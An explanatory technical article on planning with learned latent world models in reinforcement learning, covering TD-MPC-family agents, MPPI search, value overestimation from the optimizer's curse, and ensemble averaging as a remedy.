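# Ensemble disagreement as a conservative objective for planning with learned latent models

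## How an agent plans with a learned latent model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or a simulated body, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the consequences of its actions, so it can search through possible plans before it acts. This search tends to choose plans whose reward the agent has overestimated. One family of remedies trains several predictors of the same quantity and lowers a plan's score where their predictions disagree. These remedies all act on the score, so this section starts with how the agent computes it.

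At every time step the environment is in some state s. For a simulated walking robot, the state consists of joint angles and velocities. The agent picks an action a, a list of numbers such as motor commands, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward r. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) sets γ from the length of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), using 0.99 for episodes of 500 decisions and 0.95 for episodes of 100. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy.

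### The parts of the agent

*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC, from which most of the agents relevant here descend. Model predictive control (MPC), an old idea from engineering, means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the start of the plan, then planning again from the resulting state. TD-MPC does this with five learned parts.

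| Part | Notation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | z = h(s) | the latent, a vector that stands in for the state |
| Latent dynamics model | z_{u+1} = f(z_u, a_u) | the next latent, given an action |
| Reward head | R(z, a) | the reward for one step |
| Value heads | V(z) or Q(z, a) | the discounted future reward |
| Policy network | π(z) | an action, directly and without search |

TD-MPC's latent only has to support predictions of reward, value and the next latent, and no part of the model reconstructs the observation. Many earlier agents learned to predict future states or video frames, which forces a model to represent details, such as shading, that don't matter for the task.

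TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 use a value head Q(z, a), which estimates the value of taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC; Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a value head V(z), which needs no action. The two serve the same purpose at the end of a plan, because the policy network can supply the action and Q(z, π(z)) can then be used in place of V(z).

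### The return estimate

To score a sequence of H actions, the agent encodes the current state into z_0, applies the dynamics model H times, adds up the predicted rewards, and finishes with the value predicted at the last latent:

Ĝ(z_0, a_0, …, a_{H−1}) = Σ_{u=0}^{H−1} γ^u R(z_u, a_u) + γ^H V(z_H)

Ĝ is the return estimate, and H is the planning horizon. Take H = 3, γ = 0.9, predicted rewards of 1, 0.5 and 2, and a predicted value of 10 at the end. Then

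Ĝ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 10 = 1 + 0.45 + 1.62 + 7.29 = 10.36.

The value head supplies 7.29 of the 10.36. Its share is much larger with the more usual γ = 0.99. If every step gave a reward of 1 forever, the true value of any state would be 100, and the estimate would consist of 2.97 from the three rewards and 97.03 from the terminal value. A 5% error in the value head would then be larger than the three rewards combined.

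An agent could try to plan without a value head by looking further ahead. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) describes a similar experiment. The researchers froze the dynamics model of trained TD-MPC2 agents, set aside the reward and value heads, and scored plans by how close the predicted physical state came to an upright, motionless pole. On two small balancing tasks, Pendulum and CartPole, horizons of 10 steps or fewer gave near-random results. The agent needed to plan 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing the pole up, whereas TD-MPC2's own planner uses 3 steps. At those long horizons, agents with state inputs recovered a return of about 900, but agents with image inputs reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole, because prediction errors compounded along the rollout. Short plans avoid most of that compounding but rely on the value head.

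### The search: MPPI

Finding the sequence with the highest Ĝ is a large search. DeepMind Control's simulated dog has 38 action dimensions, so a three-step plan for it is a list of 114 numbers. TD-MPC2 uses Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), which samples plans at random and needs no gradients. It maintains a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every action dimension at every step, and refines it in rounds:

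1. Encode the current observation into z_0. Start μ from the plan of the previous decision, shifted by one step, and start σ wide.
2. Roll the policy network out through the dynamics model to get 24 candidate sequences of three actions.
3. Draw another 488 sequences from the Gaussian, which makes 512 in all.
4. Compute Ĝ for each of the 512.
5. Keep the 64 highest-scoring sequences, the elites. Give each elite the weight exp(τĜ), with τ = 0.5, and replace μ and σ by the weighted mean and standard deviation of the elites, holding σ between 0.05 and 2.
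6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for six rounds in total, or eight if the action has 20 or more dimensions.
7. Draw a sequence from the final distribution, execute only its first action, observe the new state, and go back to step 1.

*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) uses the figure of 488 because it counts the policy network's candidates among the 512, whereas the original TD-MPC added them on top. Step 5 favors higher-scoring elites fairly strongly, giving an elite that scores two points above another about 2.7 times its weight. Step 7 discards two of the three planned actions so that the agent can replan from each new observation, which corrects whatever the model got wrong about the previous step.

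According to *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), planning takes 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 model evaluations per decision. How much planning helps depends on the task. In tests by Goh and colleagues, TD-MPC2 averaged a return of 820 on DeepMind Control with the planner and 560 with the policy network alone. The planner took 27.3 milliseconds per step and the policy network took 1.9. On the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, the planner succeeded 84% of the time and the policy network 82%. Cutting the samples from 512 to 64 lowered the DeepMind Control return to 639 but barely reduced the planning time, most of which is fixed overhead on the graphics processor.

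### How the parts learn

The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on short segments from it. The encoder turns the first observation of a segment into a latent, and the dynamics model rolls forward from there under the recorded actions. At each step of this imagined rollout, training reduces three errors:

- Latent consistency: the distance between the predicted next latent and the encoding of the observation that really followed.
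- Reward prediction: the gap between the reward head's output and the recorded reward.
- Value prediction: the gap between the value head's output and a value target.

TD-MPC2 halves the weight of prediction errors with each step of the rollout, so the model mostly learns to predict accurately a few steps ahead.

The buffer does not contain the true value of a state, which depends on the whole future, so temporal-difference learning computes a value target from the recorded reward and a later prediction: y = r + γQ(z′, π(z′)), where z′ is the next latent. A slowly updated copy of the value heads computes the right-hand side so that the target changes slowly during training. TD-MPC2 uses the lower of two randomly chosen heads here to guard against overestimation. BMPC instead encodes a stored observation, chooses the action with the policy network, and takes both the reward and the next latent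 from the learned networks. In both versions, the value heads learn partly from their own earlier output, so an error can feed back into later targets.

The reward and value heads train mainly on latents that the dynamics model produced, and only the first latent of each segment comes straight from the encoder. Suppose the dynamics model always predicts a slightly wrong latent for a certain landing. A value head that trains on these imagined latents learns the right value for the wrong latent, while a head that doesn't could give a wrong value there at planning time. *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) calls this value-equivalent training.

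*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) introduced the term "value equivalence". Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates, which compute a new value target from a reward and a later value. Such a model may be wrong about the state as long as it gets the values right. Grimm lists MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, among the examples. TD-MPC agents are a mixed case because the latent consistency loss still ties imagined latents to real ones. Training also couples the heads to the dynamics model, because they learn to compensate for that particular model's errors, and this compensation may not carry over to another model.

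### Several heads and two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of heads that predict the same quantity from the same latent. The heads have the same architecture and train on the same data, but they start from different random weights, so they learn slightly different functions. Where the buffer holds many similar situations, training has brought their predictions close together. Elsewhere, their predictions depend more on their starting weights.

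Five value heads might output 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 at a familiar latent, and 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 at an unfamiliar one. Both sets average 10, so a planner that uses only the mean ranks the two latents equally. But the standard deviation is 0.14 at the familiar latent and 2.8 at the unfamiliar one. This standard deviation is called the disagreement, or spread, of the heads.

Researchers use the spread of the ensemble's predictions as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate, unlike randomness in the world. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. After three samples, the ensemble heads may still predict different averages. With enough samples, they all predict about 5 and the spread nearly vanishes, but the next reward remains unpredictable. A small spread therefore indicates, at best, that the heads have had enough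 data to estimate the average, not that the outcome is predictable.

An agent can also have several dynamics heads. Let f_i be the i-th dynamics head and V_j the j-th value head. Rolling out a plan with f_i and using V_j to estimate the value of the final state gives one return estimate, Ĝ(i, j). EfficientTDMPC, the agent of Evers and colleagues, has four dynamics heads and two value heads, so it has eight return estimates for every plan.

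### From TD-MPC to BMPC

TD-MPC (2022) had two value heads and about a million parameters, and its developers tuned its settings for each task. It was the first documented method to solve DeepMind Control's dog tasks. TD-MPC2 (2023) increased these to five value heads and five million parameters, normalised the latent to stop training from diverging, and used the same settings for 104 tasks.

BMPC (2025) was motivated by a problem in TD-MPC2, whose planner performed well on hard tasks such as Humanoid Run and Dog Run while its policy network barely improved. The value heads estimate the value of following the policy network, so the planner judged the end of each plan by how well a much weaker controller would do from there. BMPC therefore trains the policy network to imitate the planner, whereas TD-MPC2 trains it to maximise Q. Two value heads were enough for this method. Stored plans become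 outdated as the networks improve, so BMPC also plans again from old states, a procedure called reanalyze. It does this for 20 states at every tenth update, which adds 10–20% to training time.

On the seven hardest DeepMind Control tasks, BMPC reached the solving threshold after an average of 90,000 environment steps, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. In ablations on Dog Run and Humanoid Run, the gain came from learning the value heads from the better policy network. Giving TD-MPC2's planner candidates from that network did not help. EfficientTDMPC (2026) builds on BMPC and doubles the horizon for acting to six.

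Four benchmarks, all simulated, supply nearly all the evidence on these agents:

- DeepMind Control (DMControl) ranges from a one-joint pendulum to the dog, with returns up to 1,000 and episodes of fixed length. BMPC and EfficientTDMPC both report on the same 28 tasks, seven of them hard.
- HumanoidBench uses a model of the Unitree H1 humanoid robot. The 14 tasks common in this literature include its hands, for 61 action dimensions, and some of them can end before the time limit, for example when the robot falls.
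- Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a window, with episodes of fixed length and success rate as the score.
- Gym, originally from OpenAI, is a general collection of environments. Research on continuous control mostly uses its locomotion tasks, such as Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode.

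## How the planner exploits errors in its own estimates

A planner exploits errors in its own estimates when it chooses action sequences because their return estimates are wrongly high. This can happen even if the networks have no systematic flaw, because errors that average to zero across all plans become an upward bias once the planner keeps the plan with the highest score.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

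Suppose MPPI samples 512 sequences that would all earn the same true return G, and the networks score sequence i at Ĝ_i = G + ε_i. The errors ε_i are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so each score is right on average. The highest of the 512 scores is not:

E[max Ĝ_i] = G + σ · E[max(x_1, …, x_512)] ≈ G + 3.04σ,

where the x_i are draws from a standard normal distribution. The factor is 1.54 for 10 plans and 2.51 for 100, so it grows slowly with the number of plans, while the bias grows in direct proportion to the noise. If σ is 5 points, the winning plan looks about 15 points better than it is.

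MPPI reduces this overestimate slightly. The 64 elites of a single round are overestimated by 1.65σ on average. According to *DPMPC* (Ye and Elsheikh, 2026), TD-MPC2's planner finishes by picking one elite at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The overestimate from one round is therefore between 1.65σ and 3.04σ.

If all plans are equally good, picking one with an inflated score does no harm, but it can lower the real return when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, a planner might choose among 256 familiar plans with a true return of 100 and 256 unfamiliar plans with a true return of 90, where the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar plans and 10 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest score is about 103 among the familiar plans and about 118 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner therefore almost always picks an unfamiliar plan,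 which it predicts will return more but which actually returns 10 points less.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a planning system for simulated driving, prove a general version. Write e(a) = Ĝ(a) − G(a) for the error on plan a, â for the plan with the highest score and a* for the plan that is truly best. Because Ĝ(â) is at least Ĝ(a*), rearranging gives

G(a*) − G(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a*).

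The left side is the regret, the real return the planner loses. If the estimates are unbiased for every fixed plan, e(a*) averages to zero, and the expected error on the chosen plan is at least as large as the expected regret. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

The inequality also implies that an error common to all plans' scores cancels out, so only differences in error between plans can mislead the choice. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li et al., 2026) separates the two kinds of error in four families of latent models on four tasks. The common error dominated the prediction error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model family and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differences between candidate plans improved their ranking more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. In a separate test on a fifth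 model, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. Planners of this kind score plans by distance to a goal in latent space, so a shift common to all the predicted latent states does not cancel exactly.

### Why refinement makes it worse

The proof assumes a fixed set of candidate plans, but MPPI's set changes because the scores from each round determine where it samples in the next.

Neural networks are mostly smooth functions, so similar plans have similar errors, and each refit moves the search towards a region where the errors are high. If each sequence had independent noise, the extra rounds would matter little. Six rounds score about 3,000 sequences, which would raise the winner's bias only from 3.04σ to about 3.5σ.

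Suppose every 114-number plan for the simulated dog has the same true return, but the estimated return rises by one point per standard deviation of the sampling distribution in one direction that involves all 114 numbers equally. The estimate for the best of 512 samples from one round is then about 3 points too high. The first round's elites are overestimated by 1.65 points on average, and the Gaussian re-centres on them. Its width barely shrinks, because the slope is spread over so many dimensions, so the second round adds almost as much error again. After the eight rounds that TD-MPC2 uses for the dog, the estimate at the centre of the search is about 12 points too high. In practice, the limits on each action would stop the error from growing earlier than this, as would any loss of true return.

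*World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) describes the same double role of the model in the cross-entropy method (CEM), a close relative of MPPI that refits its sampling distribution to the best-scoring candidates (the elites). The model's scores determine both the final sequence and, through each refit, which candidates the planner evaluates next.

The search also moves away from the model's training data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compared prediction errors on recorded action sequences with errors on the planner's own candidates. The errors were several times larger on the candidates for a model that plans over raw actions and for one that plans over compressed action codes. The increase was smaller for a third model, which was trained to align its action codes with the planner's starting distribution.

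Experiments that vary the amount of search give mixed results:

- In one scene studied in *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a learned planner that stopped after 4 updates found a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 and completed the task. After 8 or 12 updates it found a plan with a predicted cost of 10.3 and failed. This is a single scene, and the paper lists contact effects and later decisions among the other possible causes.
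- *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gave two samplers 128 times as many sequences. On one navigation task, MPPI's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15 while CEM's slipped from 0.98 to 0.94, and CEM's rate of safety violations rose from 0.18 to 0.26. On a second task both returns improved, with little change in violations.
- In *Fewer Steps, Better Plans* (2026), which tests navigation models, a second round of CEM lowered the real trajectory error in all four combinations of model and dataset.

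More search therefore helps when the model ranks the new candidates correctly. The arithmetic above describes what happens when it doesn't.

### Two plans and five heads

Five value heads make the problem visible. Suppose they lead to these return estimates for two plans:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 102 | 98 | 101 | 99 | 100 | 1.4 |
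| Plan B | 140 | 70 | 120 | 95 | 105 | 106 | 23.5 |

A planner that uses only the first head picks plan B and expects a return of 140. If it used only the second head, it would pick plan A, because that head estimates plan B's return at 70. The planner can tell that the estimate of 140 is less trustworthy than the estimate of 100 only by comparing the heads. Plan B may be better, since three of the five heads prefer it, but a planner choosing among hundreds of plans like B would nearly always find one with a large positive error. With noise of 23.5 and 512 such plans, the chosen plan's estimate would be about 70 points too high.

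### The planner's data and the policy network's actions

Besides the random errors discussed so far, TD-MPC agents have a second source of error in how they learn values. TD-MPC2's value target uses the reward and next latent z′ that result from an action the planner chose, but it takes the later value from π(z′), an action from the policy network. If the planner and the policy network behave differently, the replay buffer may contain nothing like that action, and the value head has to extrapolate. This mismatch between the training data and the inputs a network must evaluate is called distribution shift. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) named the gap between the planner and the policy network "actor divergence".

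In ordinary trial-and-error learning, overestimation tends to correct itself because the agent tries the overrated action, gets a low reward and learns from it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)2*, use a six-state graph to show why a planner can prevent this correction. Two of the states are terminal, and the value head overrates one of them. When the agent starts on the left, one step of lookahead leads it to the better terminal state, so it never visits the overrated one and the error remains. When it starts on the right, the same error sends it to the wrong terminal state. A greedy policy would have gone to the overrated state and corrected its value.

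Lin and colleagues then measured the error in TD-MPC2. They compared the value heads' output with the average discounted return of 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone:

| Task | Action dimensions | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand (DMControl) | 4 | 15% |
| Dog Trot (DMControl) | 38 | 231% |
| Slide (HumanoidBench) | 61 | 746% |
| Run (HumanoidBench) | 61 | 2,159% |

On the last task, the estimate was more than 22 times the true value. The percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast because they are errors divided by the policy network's return, which is small on hard tasks.

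The choice of reference matters too. Ye and Elsheikh split the error of a value head V, measured against the planner's return V^π, into two parts, where V^p is the return of the policy network:

V − V^π = (V − V^p) + (V^p − V^π).

The value head's error relative to the planner's return has two parts. The first is the error in estimating the policy network's value, which Lin and colleagues measured. The second comes from actor divergence and is usually negative, because the planner usually outperforms the policy network. A value head could therefore greatly overestimate the policy network's value and still underestimate the planner's. If it overestimates the planner's return, the first part outweighs the second.

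Lin and colleagues also argue that the errors accumulate over training. Their theorem bounds the performance gap between the planner and the policy network by a sum that includes the previous gap and the previous value error. With γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 3, the bound multiplies the previous gap by about 66 and the previous value error by about 13,000. They call the bound "quite loose", and it allows runaway growth without showing that growth occurs, so the measurements are stronger evidence.

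### Adding a planner to an agent that had none

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) isolates the planner's effect by adding TD-MPC2's MPPI procedure to MR.Q and by running TD-MPC2 with its policy network alone. MR.Q normally acts with its policy network. It trains reward and dynamics predictors much like TD-MPC2's, but only to learn useful latents.

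They recorded two errors for each agent: the error of the predicted latents over three steps, and the gap between the return estimate and the return that the simulator produced. The latent errors were comparable, and MR.Q's was the lower of the two on 13 of 17 tasks. Even so, planning lowered MR.Q's return on 16 of the 17 and raised TD-MPC2's on 12. Some of the results:

| Task | Return-estimate error, MR.Q | Return-estimate error, TD-MPC2 | Effect of planning on MR.Q | Effect of planning on TD-MPC2 |
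|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Stand | 4.0 | 41.2 | −757 | +234 |
| Dog Trot | 3.3 | 69.3 | −207 | +80 |
| Walker Run | 12.5 | 12.2 | −263 | +158 |
| Dog Stand | 15.5 | 3.7 | −238 | −349 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 208 | 60 | −8,395 | +6,502 |
| Ant (Gym) | 137 | 539 | +166 | −1,901 |

Gym returns have a different scale from the DMControl returns in the first four rows. On Humanoid Stand, MR.Q's return estimates were ten times as accurate as TD-MPC2's, yet planning lowered MR.Q's return by 757 points on a task with a maximum of 1,000. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* similarly reports that, across 30 DMControl tasks, the reward of a multi-task TD-MPC2 agent did not correlate with the accuracy of its latent rollouts.

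Chang and colleagues then compared the value estimates at the end of training with the discounted returns of the controller that collected the data, over 10 seeds. For agents with a planner, that controller was the planner. Adding the planner to MR.Q produced overestimation in nearly every environment. The overestimation was smallest on Ant, the only task where planning helped MR.Q. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimation was still high on Dog Stand, Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d, the five tasks where it did better without its planner.

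This match across tasks is a correlation, and a model can have high average accuracy but still make large errors on the few candidates the search selects. MR.Q's model might be worse on those candidates. An intervention gives stronger evidence that overestimation is the cause. When Chang and colleagues took the minimum over ten value heads in an agent called MRS.Q, the overestimation and most of the damage from planning disappeared.

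### Bringing the policy network closer to the planner

A different remedy is to reduce the distribution shift rather than adjust the value estimates. If the policy network proposes actions like those the planner has executed, the value targets use actions that the buffer covers.

Lin and colleagues' agent, TD-M(PC)², makes this change in fewer than ten lines of TD-MPC2's code. The policy network normally learns to maximise Q plus a term that rewards varied actions. TD-M(PC)² adds β log μ(a|s), where μ is the action distribution that the planner stored for that state. This term penalises actions far from the planner's. Overestimation fell on all four tasks where they had measured it earlier, and the average return on HumanoidBench more than doubled. In tests on two tasks, a weaker penalty and pure imitation of the planner performed about as well. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning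 to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) also reports little sensitivity to the strength of such a penalty, with its agent scoring between 567 and 580 on Humanoid Run across a ninetyfold range of settings.

*Bootstrap Off-Policy with World Model* (Zhan et al., 2025) introduces BOOM, which combines value maximisation with imitation of the planner. BOOM gives more weight to stored actions with a high estimated value, because the quality of the planner's actions varies across the buffer. BMPC relies on imitation alone, which makes reanalyze, the replanning of stored states, important. Performance dropped considerably when Wang and colleagues replanned less often or never.

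The need for fresh plans is also the main objection to these remedies. Chang and colleagues compared the actions that each controller chose at intervals of 1,000 training steps and found that the planner's choices changed far more than the policy network's. A policy network that imitates the planner therefore has a target that keeps changing. Ye and Elsheikh favour imitation but acknowledge a similar problem in their own agent. Its stored plans lag behind the current planner, and they attribute part of its remaining value error to that lag.

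In the tests of Chang and colleagues, after a million steps, the three agents improved on TD-MPC2 in some domains and fell behind it in others. Gym scores are relative to TD3, a standard agent without a planner, and the others are returns divided by 1,000:

| Agent | Gym | DMControl | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
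| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

MR.Q, which has no planner, scored 1.46 on Gym, more than twice as much as any of the planning methods compared. But the ranking on HumanoidBench depends on the tasks and the length of training. After two million steps on seven tasks with hands, Ye and Elsheikh found that BOOM scored well above BMPC. The per-task results in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) are also uneven. On the Run task, TD-MPC2 scored 196 and TD-M(PC)² scored 852. On the hardest balancing task, TD-MPC2, BMPC, BOOM and TD-M(PC)² all scored about 100, against a target of 800.

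Chang and colleagues show that the planner's actions drift and that agents trained to imitate the planner score lower than their own, but they don't show that the drift causes the lower scores. Ye and Elsheikh suggest another explanation: MPPI can settle on different good plans from the same state, so its actions may form several clusters, which the usual Gaussian policy network cannot represent. They replaced that network with a diffusion model, which builds an action by removing noise in steps, and trained it on several stored plans per state. On HumanoidBench's Run task, its value error relative to the planner's return was 6.8% after two million steps, compared with 29% for BOOM and 76% for BMPC. At least on that task, imitation can bring values close to the planner's true return if the policy network can represent the planner's actions.

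### When the model is perfect and the search still fails

Planning can fail even when the planner's estimates are correct. Chang and colleagues construct a chain of states in which one action, a_0, moves the agent forward and every other action sends it to a permanent dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain. The planner has a perfect dynamics model and value function, and it samples action sequences uniformly at random.

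A sequence of n actions has value only if all n are a_0. With A actions to choose from and m sampled sequences, the probability of finding at least one such sequence is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m.

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, the probability that the planner samples the rewarded sequence is 0.63 at a horizon of 3 and about 0.0000001 at a horizon of 10. An ensemble cannot help when the planner misses that sequence, because all its heads would correctly assign a value of zero to every sampled sequence. Choosing the action with the highest value at each step would solve the task without any search.

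TD-MPC2 is less exposed to this problem than the uniform sampler, because it plans only three steps ahead and includes sequences from the policy network among its candidates. But when the search finds only worthless sequences, as in this example, even a slightly noisy value function would lead the planner to pick whichever of the 1,000 had the largest error, and its estimate would be about 3.2σ too high.

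## Averaging return estimates over several heads

The most direct remedy for planner exploitation is to score each plan with the mean of several heads' return estimates. A plan then gets an inflated score only if the heads' errors are high on average, which happens less often than a high error in one particular head. Averaging helps less when the heads make similar errors.

### How much error averaging removes

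Suppose N heads estimate the return of the same plan, whose true return is G. Head k's estimate is

Ĝ_k = G + b + ε_k,

where b is a bias common to all the heads and ε_k is the head's own error, with mean 0 and variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two heads, so that ρ = 0 means unrelated errors and ρ = 1 means identical ones. The variance of the averaged error adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

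Var[(ε_1 + … + ε_N)/N] = (1/N²)[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

*Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026) gives the same formula for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Its square root is the typical error of the mean, here as a multiple of σ:

| Heads | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
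| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Extra heads shrink only the term (1 − ρ)/N, so the error never falls below √ρ · σ. At ρ = 0.5, eight heads reduce the error less than two independent heads would. Heads that learn from the same data through the same encoder tend to make similar errors, so the column for ρ = 0 is a best case.

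Averaging does not change the bias b. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows that a forest has the same bias as any one of its trees, and this argument also applies to heads. If all the heads learned from the same inflated value targets and overrate a certain landing by 10 points, their mean overrates it by 10 points too. Making the heads more different can also increase their bias. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) describes how extra randomness in training lowers the correlation between trees but can raise the bias of each one.

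Averaging matters to a planner only if it changes the choice of plan. In the earlier example, the planner chooses among 256 familiar plans with a true return of 100 and 256 unfamiliar plans with noisier estimates and a true return of 90. With one head, the best unfamiliar plan scores about 118 and the best familiar plan about 103. With eight heads whose errors are independent, these scores fall to about 100 and 101, so the planner usually picks a familiar plan. At ρ = 0.5, the scores are about 111 and 102, and the planner still almost always picks an unfamiliar plan, which is 10 points worse. Even an unlimited number of heads would leave the best unfamiliar score at about 110. In this example, averaging can put the familiar plans ahead only if ρ is below about 0.15, however many heads are used.

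The two plans with five heads show the same limitation on a smaller scale. Plan B still has the higher mean over the five heads, but its score is 106 instead of the first head's 140. If the heads' errors are independent and their standard deviation equals the spread of 23.5, the standard error of this mean is 23.5/√5, or about 10.5, nearly twice plan B's lead of 6 points. Plan A's mean of 100 has a standard error below 1. A planner that uses only the mean ignores this difference. If it searched 512 plans like B, the winning score would be about 32 points too high, compared with about 70 for a single head.

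Some overestimation remains because the same heads both choose the plan and estimate its return. In *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning*, Peer, Tessler and colleagues (2021) use one member of the ensemble to pick the action and the mean of the others to estimate its value. When the errors are independent, this removes the upward bias. The estimate is then on average below the value of the best action, because the member that chooses sometimes picks a worse one. For two options with normally distributed errors, they prove that the most accurate method uses less than half of its data for the choice and the rest for the estimate. Separating the two steps helps with value targets, where the estimate itself matters. A planner needs the right choice, and leaving that choice to one head would let the planner exploit that head's errors again.

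### Earlier ensembles: PETS and STEVE

An agent with several dynamics models could average the states they predict or the returns that follow from those states, and the two methods can give very different return estimates. If one model predicts that a robot passes an obstacle on the left and another predicts that it passes on the right, the average state puts the robot inside the obstacle. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, note that more generally, reducing a prediction to its mean biases the value estimate when the value function is nonlinear.

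*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling, which scores an action sequence by its average predicted return. PETS trains five dynamics networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, so it can represent randomness in the environment. To score a sequence, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and rolls each one forward through one of the networks, drawing every next state at random from the network's prediction. It then averages the total predicted reward over the particles. Rewards beyond the planning horizon don't affect the score because PETS has no value head.

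Chua and colleagues tried two ways of assigning particles to networks. One draws a new network for each particle at every step. The other, TS∞, keeps the same network for each particle throughout the rollout, because the real dynamics don't change halfway through a plan. TS∞ also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Differences between particles that share a network come from randomness in the environment, while differences between the networks' averages come from lack of data.

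On four simulated tasks, PETS needed fewer than 100 episodes to match the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free agent. The choice of network affected performance more than how the particles moved through the ensemble. Ensembles of networks that model randomness did best on every task except cartpole, the simplest. Chua and colleagues found that ensembling helped both types of network, but a single network that models randomness still outperformed an ensemble of networks that don't.

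STEVE, or stochastic ensemble value expansion, uses an ensemble to compute value targets and acts without a planner. Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, began with a known problem. A longer rollout relies less on the value network, which may be wrong, but more on the dynamics model, which may also be wrong. STEVE rolls the policy network's actions forward through four dynamics models and evaluates each rollout with four reward networks and four value networks, which gives 64 estimates for every rollout length. It then averages over the lengths, weighting each length's mean estimate by the inverse of its variance:

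w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²).

If the estimates from two rollout lengths have variances of 1 and 4, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which minimise the variance of the combined estimate when the estimates are independent. The squared error also includes a bias term, which Buckman and colleagues dropped because they had no reliable way to estimate it. A rollout length on which all 64 estimates are wrong by the same amount would therefore get a large weight.

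Buckman and colleagues tested STEVE on a chain of 100 states with a model that jumps to a random state 10% of the time. Fixed-length rollouts made the value estimates diverge, whereas STEVE reached the correct values about twice as fast as ordinary temporal-difference learning. In ablations on a larger control task, an agent that used the same networks but weighted the return estimates equally learned quickly at first, then fell behind the model-free baseline. They ran each ablation only twice, so this is modest evidence that the weighting matters.

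### Eight estimates in EfficientTDMPC

PETS and STEVE train their dynamics models separately from any value network. That is harder to do in a TD-MPC agent, whose reward and value heads learn to compensate for the errors of one particular dynamics model. EfficientTDMPC handles this by training the reward and value heads on every dynamics head's latents. Evers and colleagues believe it is the first agent to combine a dynamics ensemble with value-equivalent training. One update works as follows:

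1. The encoder turns the first observation of a stored segment into a latent.
2. Each of the four dynamics heads rolls the recorded actions forward from that latent, which produces four different series of predicted latents.
3. Each dynamics head learns to match the encodings of the observations that really followed.
4. The single reward head and both value heads learn from all four series. The targets are the same for each series, because the true reward and the value of the true state don't depend on which dynamics head made the prediction.

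The value target is also an average. For a stored state with latent z, the policy network proposes an action a, and each dynamics head f_i predicts the next latent. The target is

y(z) = R(z, a) + γ · (1/4) Σ_i V̄(f_i(z, a)),

where V̄ is the mean of the slowly updated copies of the two value heads. Unlike the PETS networks, the four dynamics heads all train on the same data.

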